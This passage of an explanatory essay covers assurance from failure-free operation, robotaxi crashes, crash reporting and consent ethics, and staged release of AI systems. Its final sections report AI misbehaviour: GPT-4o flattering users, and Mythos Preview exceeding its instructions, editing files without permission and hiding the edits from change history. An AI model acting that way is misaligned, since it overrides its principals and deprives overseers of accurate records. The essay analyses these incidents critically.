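- Several teams can write separate versions of a program so that one covers for another, but the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.
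- A mathematical proof applies to a description of the system and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, concluded that their message about the limits of testing still held after 20 years. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but this shifted the doubt to whether the simulation and the checks on its results could be trusted. They also objected to being credited with fixed numerical limits on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and on the evidence that engineers can collect about it.

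Their most practical suggestion is to design the surroundings so that the software doesn't have to be so reliable. Under British nuclear guidelines, for example, engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so they had to add separate safeguards. Robox's low speed, foam bumpers and independent stopping processor served a similar purpose in the exhibition hall.

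### Starting from some confidence

Aircraft enter service although nobody can show in advance that they meet the target, and *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) gives an argument for allowing this. Airbus A320s had made over 62 million flights, while flight tests before certification might number about 1,000. But at the outset, a regulator needs confidence only in the first six months of a small fleet. If those months pass without failures, they give confidence in the next six months with more aircraft.

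Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, work out how fast gradual exposure may proceed. Their method begins with P, the probability that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap. The assessor decides beforehand whether a mishap means a fatal accident, any accident or a near miss. The method makes no assumption about how bad the system is if it does have a fault, and uses the worst case.

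Suppose the fault, if there is one, gave the system a chance x of getting through its past exposure cleanly. If the next stage is k times as long as all past exposure, the chance of getting through both is x^(k+1). Given a clean past, the chance that the next stage is also clean is then

[P + (1 − P)·x^(k+1)] ÷ [P + (1 − P)·x]

The worst case is the value of x that makes this smallest. If P is 0.9 and k is 5, the worst x is about 0.69, which corresponds to a fault that occurs about once in 2.7 times the past exposure, and the chance of a clean stage is 94%. A fault that occurs often would probably have appeared already, and an extremely rare one would probably not appear in the next stage either.

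The table gives the prior confidence P that an operator needs for a 95% chance of a clean next stage.

| Length of next stage, compared with all past exposure | Prior confidence needed |
|---|---|
| One-fifth | 50% |
| Half | 72% |
| Equal | 82% |
| Five times | 92% |
| Ten times | 93% |
| A hundred times | 95% |

An operator who is 82% sure at the start can double the total exposure with 95% confidence, while one with a uniform prior has only even odds. To increase exposure a hundredfold with 95% confidence, an operator must already be 95% sure at the start, so the failure-free record adds almost nothing to that confidence.

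These multiples apply to operating hours, and a growing fleet uses up those hours faster. With k = 5, a fleet of constant size that has run cleanly for one year can count on five more clean years. If the fleet grows by the same number of vehicles every month, its total exposure grows with the square of time, and after one clean year it can count on only √6 − 1, or about 1.45, more. In one of the paper's examples, a company quadruples production after five years, and the period it can count on drops at once from 7.2 years to 4.5. If the fleet keeps doubling at regular intervals, the period never exceeds about 2.6 doubling times, however long the clean record.

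A single mishap caused by the system reduces P to zero. Bishop and colleagues think this is reasonable early on. For a car meant to have fewer than one serious accident per 100 million kilometres, an accident in the first 100,000 is a strong warning. Later it is too harsh, because even a car that just meets the target has about a 50% chance of an accident in its first 70 million kilometres. Ordinary statistics work once there are many accidents, but Bishop and colleagues leave the period in between for future research.

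The method fits a driverless factory crane or metro train better than a robotaxi, since nobody has good grounds to believe that a robotaxi's software is free of dangerous faults. For cars on public roads, the paper relies instead on the belief that any remaining faults are too rare to matter during a short trial. Suppose a company is 80% sure that its cars have no more than one accident in 100 million kilometres, and it wants a 90% chance of a clean trial. That makes k equal to 3. The company can run one car for a month, three cars the next month and nine the month after. If all 13 car-months are clean, they support 39 more, a little over four months with nine cars.

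All of this depends on P, which comes from the judgement of people who may be keen to launch. Bishop and colleagues point out that expensive, carefully checked systems have entered service with a high chance of failure. Early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the original Ariane 5 control software was certain to destroy the rocket. Strigini (2025) shows how much a modest doubt can change an estimate of risk. Suppose engineers are 90% sure of an analysis that puts the chance of a mishap at 1 in 10 million per mission, but the chance could be 1 in 100 if they are wrong. The overall chance is then about 1 in 1,000 (10% of 1 in 100), and the 1 in 10 million figure hardly affects it.

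Still, a company that has to state P gives the regulator a number to challenge. If the company says 92%, the regulator can ask how many of its earlier systems, approved with the same confidence, went on to have a dangerous fault.

### What a change does to the earlier evidence

Every result so far assumes that the robot and its surroundings stay the same. At two million miles a week, Waymo would need more than two and a half years to drive 275 million miles, without changing its software or fixing known faults in it.

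In an invented example, a fleet has run for a million hours without a dangerous failure, so by the rule of three its failure rate is, with 95% confidence, at most one per 333,000 hours. An update then has a 2% chance of introducing a fault that causes a dangerous failure once in 100 hours on average. Just after the update, the expected failure rate from this possible fault alone is 0.02 × 0.01 per hour, or one per 5,000 hours. The earlier million hours cannot lower this estimate, because the fault did not exist during them.

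Further hours without a failure can restore confidence in the new version, but the number needed depends on how often the possible fault would strike. If it would strike about once in 100 hours, 300 failure-free hours reduce the chance that it is present from 2% to about 0.1%. If it would strike only once in 100,000 hours, the same reduction takes 300,000 hours.

The record from before a software update keeps some of its value, because an update usually leaves much of the software unchanged. How much value it keeps depends on whether engineers know which behaviour the update could affect. Waymo seems not to have expected its August 2025 software release to change how its cars behaved near school buses.

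Later researchers have looked for cautious ways to keep using evidence gathered before a change. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes some of this work, including results that let safe operation before a change count afterwards if there is good reason to believe that the change was an improvement. Similarly, Bishop and colleagues point out that if a company can show convincingly that an update did not make the vehicle less safe, which is the difficult part, it can treat the old hours as if the new version had driven them, and any error will understate the new version's safety.

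A new place raises the same problem, because the robot may meet familiar situations in different proportions or meet new ones. Even a milder place needs some fresh evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which adverse scenarios make up 14% of driving in the old context and 9% in the new one. The assessor starts out 80% confident that the vehicle is safe enough and 90% confident that the new context is no worse than the old. With 200 clean scenarios in the new context and none in the old, confidence in the vehicle's safety rises to 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old context raises it only to about 90%. In this example, further old scenarios add little, and less than new ones do, because the remaining doubt is largely about whether the old context resembles the new one, which more driving in the old context cannot settle.

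Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer driving to predict winter safety. They also note that a single test vehicle cannot sample all the regions where a future fleet will run.

These calculations assume that nothing changes. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman wrote that this assumption is normally wrong. A reply agreed but defended the calculations as a test of the best possible case. If a company claims more than its record would support even with the same software on the same streets, a regulator can reject the claim without working out how much the changes matter.

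## Harm done during exposure, and who consents to it

Every hour of exposure that those calculations require puts people near a machine that may still have a dangerous fault, and most of them did not choose to be near it. The risk at Expo.02 was small because the robots were slow, but a car can kill someone. In three cases, a self-driving car hit a pedestrian, and official or company accounts describe the parts played by the machine, its supervisors and the company.

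### Tempe, 2018: a test car kills a pedestrian

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph with one employee behind the wheel. The NTSB report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash almost second by second.

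The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was more than 100 metres away. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle, switching back and forth several times. Each time it switched, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept treating her as stationary or as traffic moving along the next lane. Its design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians.

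The software did not calculate that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause at this point to avoid braking hard for false alarms, and the operator got no warning during it. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. Based on the police's estimate of its braking ability, it needed about 21 metres to stop when the pause began, and it had about 22. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but much more slowly.

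Uber's system disabled Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving because the two sets of radar were likely to interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

Uber relied on the operator to make up for these limits. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. Uber had put two people in each car until autumn 2017, when it removed the second to run more cars. A camera filmed the operators, but managers seldom checked the video. They still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018, which should have prompted more checks. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash.

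The Uber division that ran the tests had no safety department or formal safety plan. The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's inadequate safety culture, the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight.

More exposure would not have helped Uber much. Its cars had already driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while the car was driving itself. Uber even used motorised dummies to train operators to expect jaywalkers, but it had not prepared its software for them. The problem did not show up in Uber's crash records, because an alert operator who brakes for a jaywalker prevents the crash. In 33 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents, another vehicle had hit the test car, and in none had the test car hit a pedestrian.

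After the fatal crash, Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months. It then brought back the second operator, removed the pause before emergency braking, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and moved its own radars to another frequency. It also changed the software to remember an object's earlier positions. Engineers could have made all of these changes beforehand. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original impact.

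### San Francisco, 2023: a robotaxi drags a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, then stopped. Next it tried to pull over with her underneath it and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

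Engineering consultants, whose main findings Cruise published, found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, and it was designed to pull over after a side impact instead of making an emergency stop. The car also misinterpreted the map and did not recognise that it was already in the outermost lane, which contributed to its pulling over. Phil Koopman adds, in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), that the car had lost track of the woman after the first car hit her, and failed to detect her underneath it although her legs were partly in view of a camera. Pulling over after a crash is meant as a safety measure, as was the hard stop that threw a shuttle passenger to the floor in Columbus.

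According to Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Cruise's remote assistants seemed to know about the dragging almost at once, but the car moved off without waiting for them. Koopman argues that the company could have prevented the dragging by making the car wait for a person's confirmation after hitting a pedestrian, or by keeping a safety driver in it.

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, including some who briefed regulators and city officials that day. Those employees planned to show a video of the dragging without describing it, and they played or tried to play the video in the meetings. Connection problems disrupted it in three of them, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise's written reports to NHTSA on 3 and 11 October also left it out. Cruise first described it in a report on 3 November, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*,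 the 2024 settlement in which the company agreed to pay $1.5 million.

NHTSA had the full video from the first day. But regulators use written reports to decide which videos to watch closely, and this report described an ordinary collision. California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

Accounts differ on whether Cruise meant to mislead regulators. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators but found no proof that anyone meant to mislead them. The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that Cruise and General Motors were both clients of the firm. In November 2024, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede or influence its investigation, and agreed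 to pay a further $500,000.

### Santa Monica, 2026: a robotaxi hits a child

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old girl got out of a car queuing near her school in Santa Monica, California, and ran across the street from behind a large SUV. An empty Waymo coming the other way at 17 mph braked but hit her, and she walked to the kerb with minor injuries, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). A remote assistant called 911 and later directed the Waymo to the kerb.

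Waymo told the Los Angeles Times that its car had slowed to less than 6 mph before contact, and that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. The model may be right about reaction times, but it compares drivers in "this same situation", which seems to include the car's initial speed of 17 mph. A careful human might have been driving more slowly because other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked cars were nearby.

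If the Waymo had been going 15 mph instead of 17, braking equally hard would have stopped it before it reached her. Equally hard braking over the same distance takes the same amount off the square of the speed, here at least 17² − 6² = 253, which is enough to stop a car going about 15.9 mph. The limit was 25 mph where she crossed, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. A human driver who treated 25 mph as a safe speed there would have hit her much harder than the Waymo did.

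As of its preliminary account of 3 March 2026, the NTSB was still investigating the crash and had made no finding on its cause. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, on 28 January 2026, and the NTSB's account gives no outcome for it.

### What companies must report

Developers learn from exposure only if people record what happens, report it to someone who can judge it, and act on it. Uber recorded its operators but seldom watched the video, and it knew about jaywalkers but did not change the software. Cruise recorded the dragging and more than 100 people discussed it, but its reports left it out. Waymo recorded and reported its school bus violations, but its first repair was incomplete, and NHTSA is investigating again, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

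Federal rules cover only crash reporting. In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes that happen while an automated system is driving or within 30 seconds after it stops driving. Companies had one day to report the most serious crashes and ten days to update the report. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, loosened these requirements.

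| Event | Report due |
|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, a pedestrian or cyclist struck, an air bag deployed or a vehicle towed away | Within five days |
| Other damage likely to exceed $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, if the car was the only vehicle involved or did the striking | By the 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, if another vehicle did the striking | Never |
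| No impact | Never |

NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff on call at weekends, while the agency often took several days to follow up. NHTSA added that most companies contact it directly after a notable crash, but this is weak assurance, because Cruise did so and failed to mention the dragging in that meeting. The one-day deadline did not help either, since Cruise met it with an incomplete report. If anything, giving companies four more days to report makes it harder for them to claim they did not know what happened.

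In 2026 NHTSA asked for approval to keep its looser crash-reporting requirements for another three years. It estimates that reporting will take the industry 19,208 hours a year, roughly ten people's full-time work, instead of 31,319. Consumer Reports objected to a different cut, which ended reports of many crashes in which a car needed towing while using driver assistance (where a human must keep watching the road). In June NHTSA also withdrew its proposal for a voluntary programme to evaluate self-driving vehicles and publish more about them, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

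The largest gap comes from the definition of a crash, which requires a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury. The order therefore doesn't cover near misses, cars that pass a stopped school bus or enter a closed lane without touching anything, or most cases of blocking an ambulance. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports that in July 2026 NHTSA's head spoke of a "clear pattern" of such interference. NHTSA can investigate events outside the order, but it has to learn of them some other way. In American aviation, NASA has run a confidential reporting scheme since 1976 that collects near misses from pilots and air traffic controllers.

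NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* does not require companies to report the size of their fleets or the distance their vehicles drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep the written description of a crash confidential.

NHTSA required more reporting from Cruise in a settlement. For two years, Cruise was to report its miles by zip code, its important software updates, and its cars' traffic violations, including those that were not ticketed. It also had to name the measurements that would make it shrink its operations. NHTSA imposed these terms only on Cruise, because of its misconduct, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis within three months. The same reports from every robotaxi company would provide much of the missing information.

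### Bystanders as subjects of an experiment

The philosopher Mike Martin and the engineer Roland Schinzinger argue in their textbook *Ethics in Engineering*, first published in 1983, that engineering is an experiment on a social scale. They reason that engineers work in partial ignorance, cannot be certain of the outcome, and learn by watching a product in use. The people a product affects are therefore human subjects, and engineers owe them much of what medical researchers owe a patient. The most important duty is to obtain informed consent, which means that a person agrees voluntarily, is competent to do so, and has the information a rational person would want.

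A passenger who orders a robotaxi comes close to meeting this standard, but a pedestrian does not. Martin and Schinzinger recognise that engineers often cannot identify individual subjects. In such cases they accept consent by proxy, in which a group representing people with similar interests and exposure to the risk agrees on their behalf after the information has spread widely.

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), the Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel calls a technology experimental when people have so little experience of using it that they cannot yet judge its risks and benefits. He thinks it is too early to ask whether such a technology is acceptable, so he asks under what conditions society may experiment with it. His 16 conditions rest on principles from medical ethics, which require researchers to avoid harm, do good, respect people's autonomy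 and treat them justly.

Uber's tests in Tempe fell short of several of these conditions. One is that there should be no other reasonable way to gain the knowledge, but testing with a dummy on a closed track would have shown how the software handled jaywalkers. Others require developers to contain the risks and monitor the experiment, but Uber had turned off the emergency braking and seldom checked its operators. Van de Poel also wants a democratically legitimate body to approve the experiment, but Arizona had no process for approving tests. Another condition is extra protection for vulnerable subjects. The woman who died had no home address, and the road she was crossing had a brick path on its median that did not lead to a crosswalk.

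California does better on approval, although the state commission allowed Waymo and Cruise to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco over the city's objections. The hardest condition to meet is that subjects should be able to withdraw. Residents can refuse to ride in a robotaxi, but they can only avoid meeting one by staying off the streets.

One objection to the concern about consent is that pedestrians haven't consented to human drivers either, including teenagers who are still learning. If a robotaxi is safer than the car it replaces, the pedestrian is better off. This is a good reply once there is evidence that the robotaxi is safer, but public testing is meant to produce that evidence, and the company that gains most from a favourable result controls most of the data. A software fault is also present in the whole fleet, while a learner's mistake is limited to one car.

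### The cost of waiting

Delay also leads to more deaths if the machines end up safer than people. Kalra and her RAND colleague David Groves made this case in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), which compared releasing self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in nearly all of their scenarios, and hundreds of thousands more in some, because the cars start saving lives sooner and the extra driving helps developers improve them.

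Suppose human drivers cause 40,000 deaths a year, and self-driving cars that are 10% safer take over a quarter of the driving. They would prevent 1,000 deaths a year (10% of 10,000), so waiting ten years for better cars would lead to 10,000 more deaths, unless the better cars later prevented enough extra deaths to make up for them.

The example assumes that the regulator knows the cars are 10% safer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that it takes 11 billion miles of driving to show a 20% improvement in the death rate. By the same method, showing a 10% improvement takes about 51 billion. If the cars are instead 10% more dangerous, they cause 1,000 extra deaths a year in the same example, and for a long time nobody can tell the two cases apart from deaths alone. Injuries and minor crashes provide evidence sooner, but they may not follow the same pattern as deaths. One reason to ask for a larger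 margin before a wide release is to allow for this uncertainty.

The argument also assumes that exposure leads to improvement, but in Tempe the cars' handling of jaywalkers had not improved after 50,000 trips. Learning takes far fewer cars than would be needed to do a quarter of the country's driving, so a regulator can allow a few hundred on the road without approving a general release.

Careless exposure also causes delay, so some safeguards save time as well as lives. The case for speed is that if mature self-driving cars would prevent 30,000 deaths a year, every week of delay means about 580 more deaths. A second operator in each test car may slow testing, but Uber lost nine months of testing after running its cars with one operator, and Cruise never recovered.

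The strength of the argument depends on the fleet. Uber's test cars had stopped carrying passengers four months before the crash, so during that time they replaced no human drivers' trips and saved no lives. Waymo's cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and keeping them off ordinary city streets now would probably lead to more deaths. That does not justify sending them into freeway construction zones, where they have no comparable record.

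Even if putting immature cars on public roads saves lives overall, they injure particular pedestrians who may never have ridden in one, while the people saved by safer cars will never know who they are. Martin and Schinzinger's case for consent concerns the injured pedestrians, and saving many lives doesn't answer it, but it does make it unreasonable to require every pedestrian's individual agreement, which would amount to a ban.

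### What a drug trial has that a robot trial lacks

Drug developers also test an uncertain product on people in stages. They usually begin with a few dozen volunteers, then move to several hundred patients, and then compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands more. An ethics committee approves the plan beforehand. Participants learn the known risks, agree in writing and may leave at any time.

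Large drug trials often also have an independent monitoring board. Its members see the results for each group as they come in, while the company and the doctors usually do not. They can recommend stopping early if the drug is doing harm, or if it works so well that withholding it from the comparison group would be wrong. The researchers write the stopping rule before the trial starts, when nobody knows which result it will favour.

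A robot trial could have a rule of the same kind. Suppose human drivers would enter closed lanes about twice over the distance a fleet will drive in one stage, and the regulator will stop the stage at the sixth entry. A fleet as good as human drivers has a less than 2% chance of reaching six entries, while one that enters closed lanes three times as often has a 55% chance. Stopping at the fifth entry raises the chance of stopping the worse fleet to 71%, but it also stops about one good fleet in 20. Regulators and companies can debate that trade-off before the stage begins, which is much easier than arguing afterward about whether the fifth entry was serious.

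Public trials of robots usually have no stopping rule and no independent board. California's DMV can halt a fleet, but it decides case by case, mostly using the company's data. Cruise's settlement came fairly close to a stopping rule, except that Cruise chose the measurements and NHTSA only had to agree to them. Newer federal practice is a little closer to trial phases. When NHTSA exempted the robotaxi company Zoox from some vehicle standards in July 2026, it kept the power to issue operating authorisations that can widen as the technology matures, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026).

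Robot trials have some advantages over drug trials. A robotaxi operator can call in its fleet within the hour, whereas a drug company cannot take back a dose. Cars also record most of what happens to them, while patients forget to mention symptoms. But robot software, unlike a drug, changes during a trial, so a monitoring board for robots would have to decide which updates restart the count of exposure.

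The biggest difference between clinical trials and robotaxi testing is that patients in a trial take the risk themselves and may benefit from it, whereas pedestrians share the risk of someone else's ride. Emergency medicine is a closer match, because a patient whose heart has stopped cannot consent to an experimental treatment. American rules allow such research only if the treatment may benefit the patients themselves and existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory. The researchers must also consult the community where the trial will take place, publish its plans and risks beforehand and its results afterwards, and appoint an independent monitoring committee. A city could ask a robotaxi company to take the same steps without getting consent from each pedestrian. The committee would need data on the company's mileage and near misses, which NHTSA's crash reports don't include.

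## What release to the public revealed about general AI systems

Companies that make general AI systems also have to choose between testing for longer and releasing to the public. Their chatbots and coding assistants attempt almost any task a user types in, so a developer cannot confine them to a few streets, but it can decide who may use a system and which requests the system answers. In a *staged release*, the developer gives more people access to the system, or adds to its abilities, one step at a time.

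### Forms of staged release

Most of these products run on a *language model*, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text how to produce more of it. Its *weights*, often billions of numbers, store what it has learned. Anyone who has the weights can run and retrain the model, while everyone else has to send requests to the developer's computers.

A developer usually starts with trusted testers, who are employees and outside specialists. Some of them form a *red team*, which tries to make the model misbehave. The developer picks the testers and often tells them what to look for, so this stage is mostly controlled testing. Exposure begins with limited access, when chosen customers use the model for their own work.

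General access opens the system to anyone, usually with safeguards. The developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests and may add *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and block some of them. In an open-weights release, the developer publishes the model itself for people to download.

A developer can withdraw a model from its own computers within about a day, but it cannot recall published weights. People who have downloaded them can retrain the model to drop its safeguards.

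### The case for iterative deployment

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, calls its policy of releasing a series of gradually stronger systems *iterative deployment*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that this gives people and governments time to understand the technology and write rules for it, and lets the developer learn from each release how to make the next one safer. In *Our approach to AI safety*, published the same year, OpenAI added that a company can learn only so much in the laboratory, because nobody can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a system.

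Before OpenAI opened GPT-3, its 2020 language model, to customers, one of its main worries was disinformation campaigns. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), it reported stopping hundreds of people who had tried to misuse the model for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products. This supports the weak claim that exposure finds failures the developers had not tested for.

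Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected in March 2025 to the way the company was applying the policy. OpenAI's newly published *How we think about safety and alignment* presented its caution over an early model, GPT-2, as a product of outdated thinking. Brundage replied that the caution had been reasonable given what people knew at the time. He also saw a burden of proof forming under which the company would keep releasing systems unless people with concerns had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

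A deeper objection to gradual release is that some failures leave no chance to learn from them. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, argues that trial and error works only while people can recover from the errors. A system might behave well while it is weak and differently once nobody can stop it. The good behaviour of earlier releases would then be poor evidence that later ones are safe, and people could be unable to recover from the first serious failure.

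Defenders of iterative deployment expect abilities to grow gradually, so that dangerous behaviour appears in milder forms first. The dispute is largely about whether this is true, and a run of successful releases is consistent with both views. Altman concedes in his essay that the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment could shift, and says OpenAI would then change its plans significantly. He names no measurement that would show this shift, although OpenAI has since set thresholds for a few dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

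### GPT-2: four sizes in nine months

GPT-2 could continue a one-sentence prompt with several paragraphs of plausible prose. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version because it feared people would use the model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It published the weights of a small version, then of three larger ones.

| 2019 | Number of weights |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
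| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

Between steps, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse and shared larger versions with outside researchers. When it published the largest version, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. OpenAI had learned more from experiments than from monitoring. Readers in a Cornell University survey gave the largest version's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly higher than the score for the next largest. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the largest version's output.

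OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages as a precaution against harm it had not yet seen, and it did not find that harm during the release. The caution may have worked, but GPT-2 may also have been too weak to be worth misusing. The delay gave OpenAI less time than planned because two graduate students published their own replica of the full model in August. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article in a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the episode partly as a way of promoting a model while withholding it.

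### Tay and Bing chat

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated an American teenager, on Twitter. Within a day users had led it to post racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it down. Peter Lee, who ran Microsoft's research division, wrote in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) that the company had stress-tested the bot and run user studies with diverse groups. It had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked the one that a coordinated group of users exploited. According to news reports, part of the trouble was that Tay would repeat whatever a user told it to.

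Microsoft had also released XiaoIce, a similar chatbot that about 40 million people in China were using, but its good record with those users was a poor predictor of how a chatbot would fare on Twitter.

Tay's failure emerged after its public release, and the earlier user studies had not revealed it. A few hundred people offered a prize for making Tay say something vile would probably have found it too. Instead, Tay went from study volunteers to all of Twitter in one step.

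Seven years later, Microsoft did start with a limited release. On 7 February 2023 it opened a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, to some people, with a waiting list for the rest. The chatbot ran on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Users soon published long conversations in which it insulted or threatened them. It told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

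Microsoft reported after the first week that 71% of user ratings of the model's answers were positive, but that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model or provoke it into a tone the company had not intended. Some people were also using the search tool for entertainment. On 17 February, Microsoft capped conversations at five questions, which it said was enough for the vast majority of users. Only about 1% of conversations had reached 50 messages. Microsoft later raised the cap in small steps.

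This failure appeared within days of the limited preview's launch because users could talk for as long as they liked. Microsoft had received an earlier warning. In November 2022, when it was testing a chatbot code-named Sydney in India, a user complained on one of its support forums that the chatbot was rude, but the preview still opened without the cap on conversation length.

### The GPT-4o update

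By the spring of 2025, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 and 25 April the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model that most of them used. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, as OpenAI acknowledged a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

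The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One altered the model's *reinforcement learning*, a training method in which the developer scores the model's answers and adjusts the model to give more of the kind that score well. OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Waymo's school bus fault had a similar origin.

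OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before launch:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good, but none of them tracked flattery |
| Trial with a small number of users, half of a comparison known as an A/B test | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on sessions by expert testers | Some testers said the model felt "slightly off" |

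OpenAI ran safety tests that could block a launch, but these dealt mostly with malicious users. When an update had good metrics but a few testers had unfavorable impressions of it, OpenAI launched it and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial tested the model with real users but missed the failure that followed. OpenAI judged the trial by thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These all measure approval, which the new training had just pushed the model to seek, so excessive flattery would count as success. The result then helped persuade the company to overrule the testers who had noticed something off.

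General release exposed the problem in about two days. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the old version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Even in that short time, a large share of those 500 million people could have used the flattering version. OpenAI had expected the original update to be subtle and had not announced it, so users had little reason to suspect that the flattery was new.

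Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) he was concerned that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones the company wanted. OpenAI's published specification for its models has a section against sycophancy. The company has since promised to block launches over behaviour problems, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement and the metrics look good. It also planned an optional early stage for users who want to give direct feedback.

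### Mythos Preview inside Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. The model was much better than its predecessors at finding flaws in software and at writing *exploits*, programs that use a flaw to break in. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives these skills as the main reason for the decision.

Anthropic's own staff used the model first. Before they could use it for coding and similar work on the company's systems, a small group spent 24 hours testing an early version for signs that it might act against the company. Among other checks, the group replayed a week of real requests that employees had sent to earlier coding assistants. The group found no sign of hidden goals, and wide internal use began on 24 February.

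The worst behaviour appeared after that. When a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation, it stopped all similar evaluations that colleagues were running, despite specific warnings to be careful. It also posted an employee's technical material on a public web page against the employee's wishes. Once, it found a way to edit files it had no permission to edit, then took steps to keep the edits out of the change history. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all in early versions. The company adjusted the training and saw no clear attempts at concealment in the final version.

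Anthropic says the 24-hour review missed all this partly because the automated tester could not convincingly imitate very long working sessions, only a few people had access, and the one-day limit encouraged them to look for blatant problems. The behaviour was also rare. Monitoring of the early versions found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts, so a reviewer who read 10,000 ordinary transcripts would have had at most a 1% chance of seeing one.

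The company found these failures during internal use because it was monitoring that use. Small pilots with outside partners brought no reports of serious incidents of this kind, but they involved far fewer sessions, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that such incidents are rare.

### What the limited stage was for

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a group of companies and software maintainers access to Mythos Preview, mainly to find failures in other people's software. Anthropic expected models with the same skills to spread soon, possibly to people who would use them carelessly, and wanted defenders to repair important software first.

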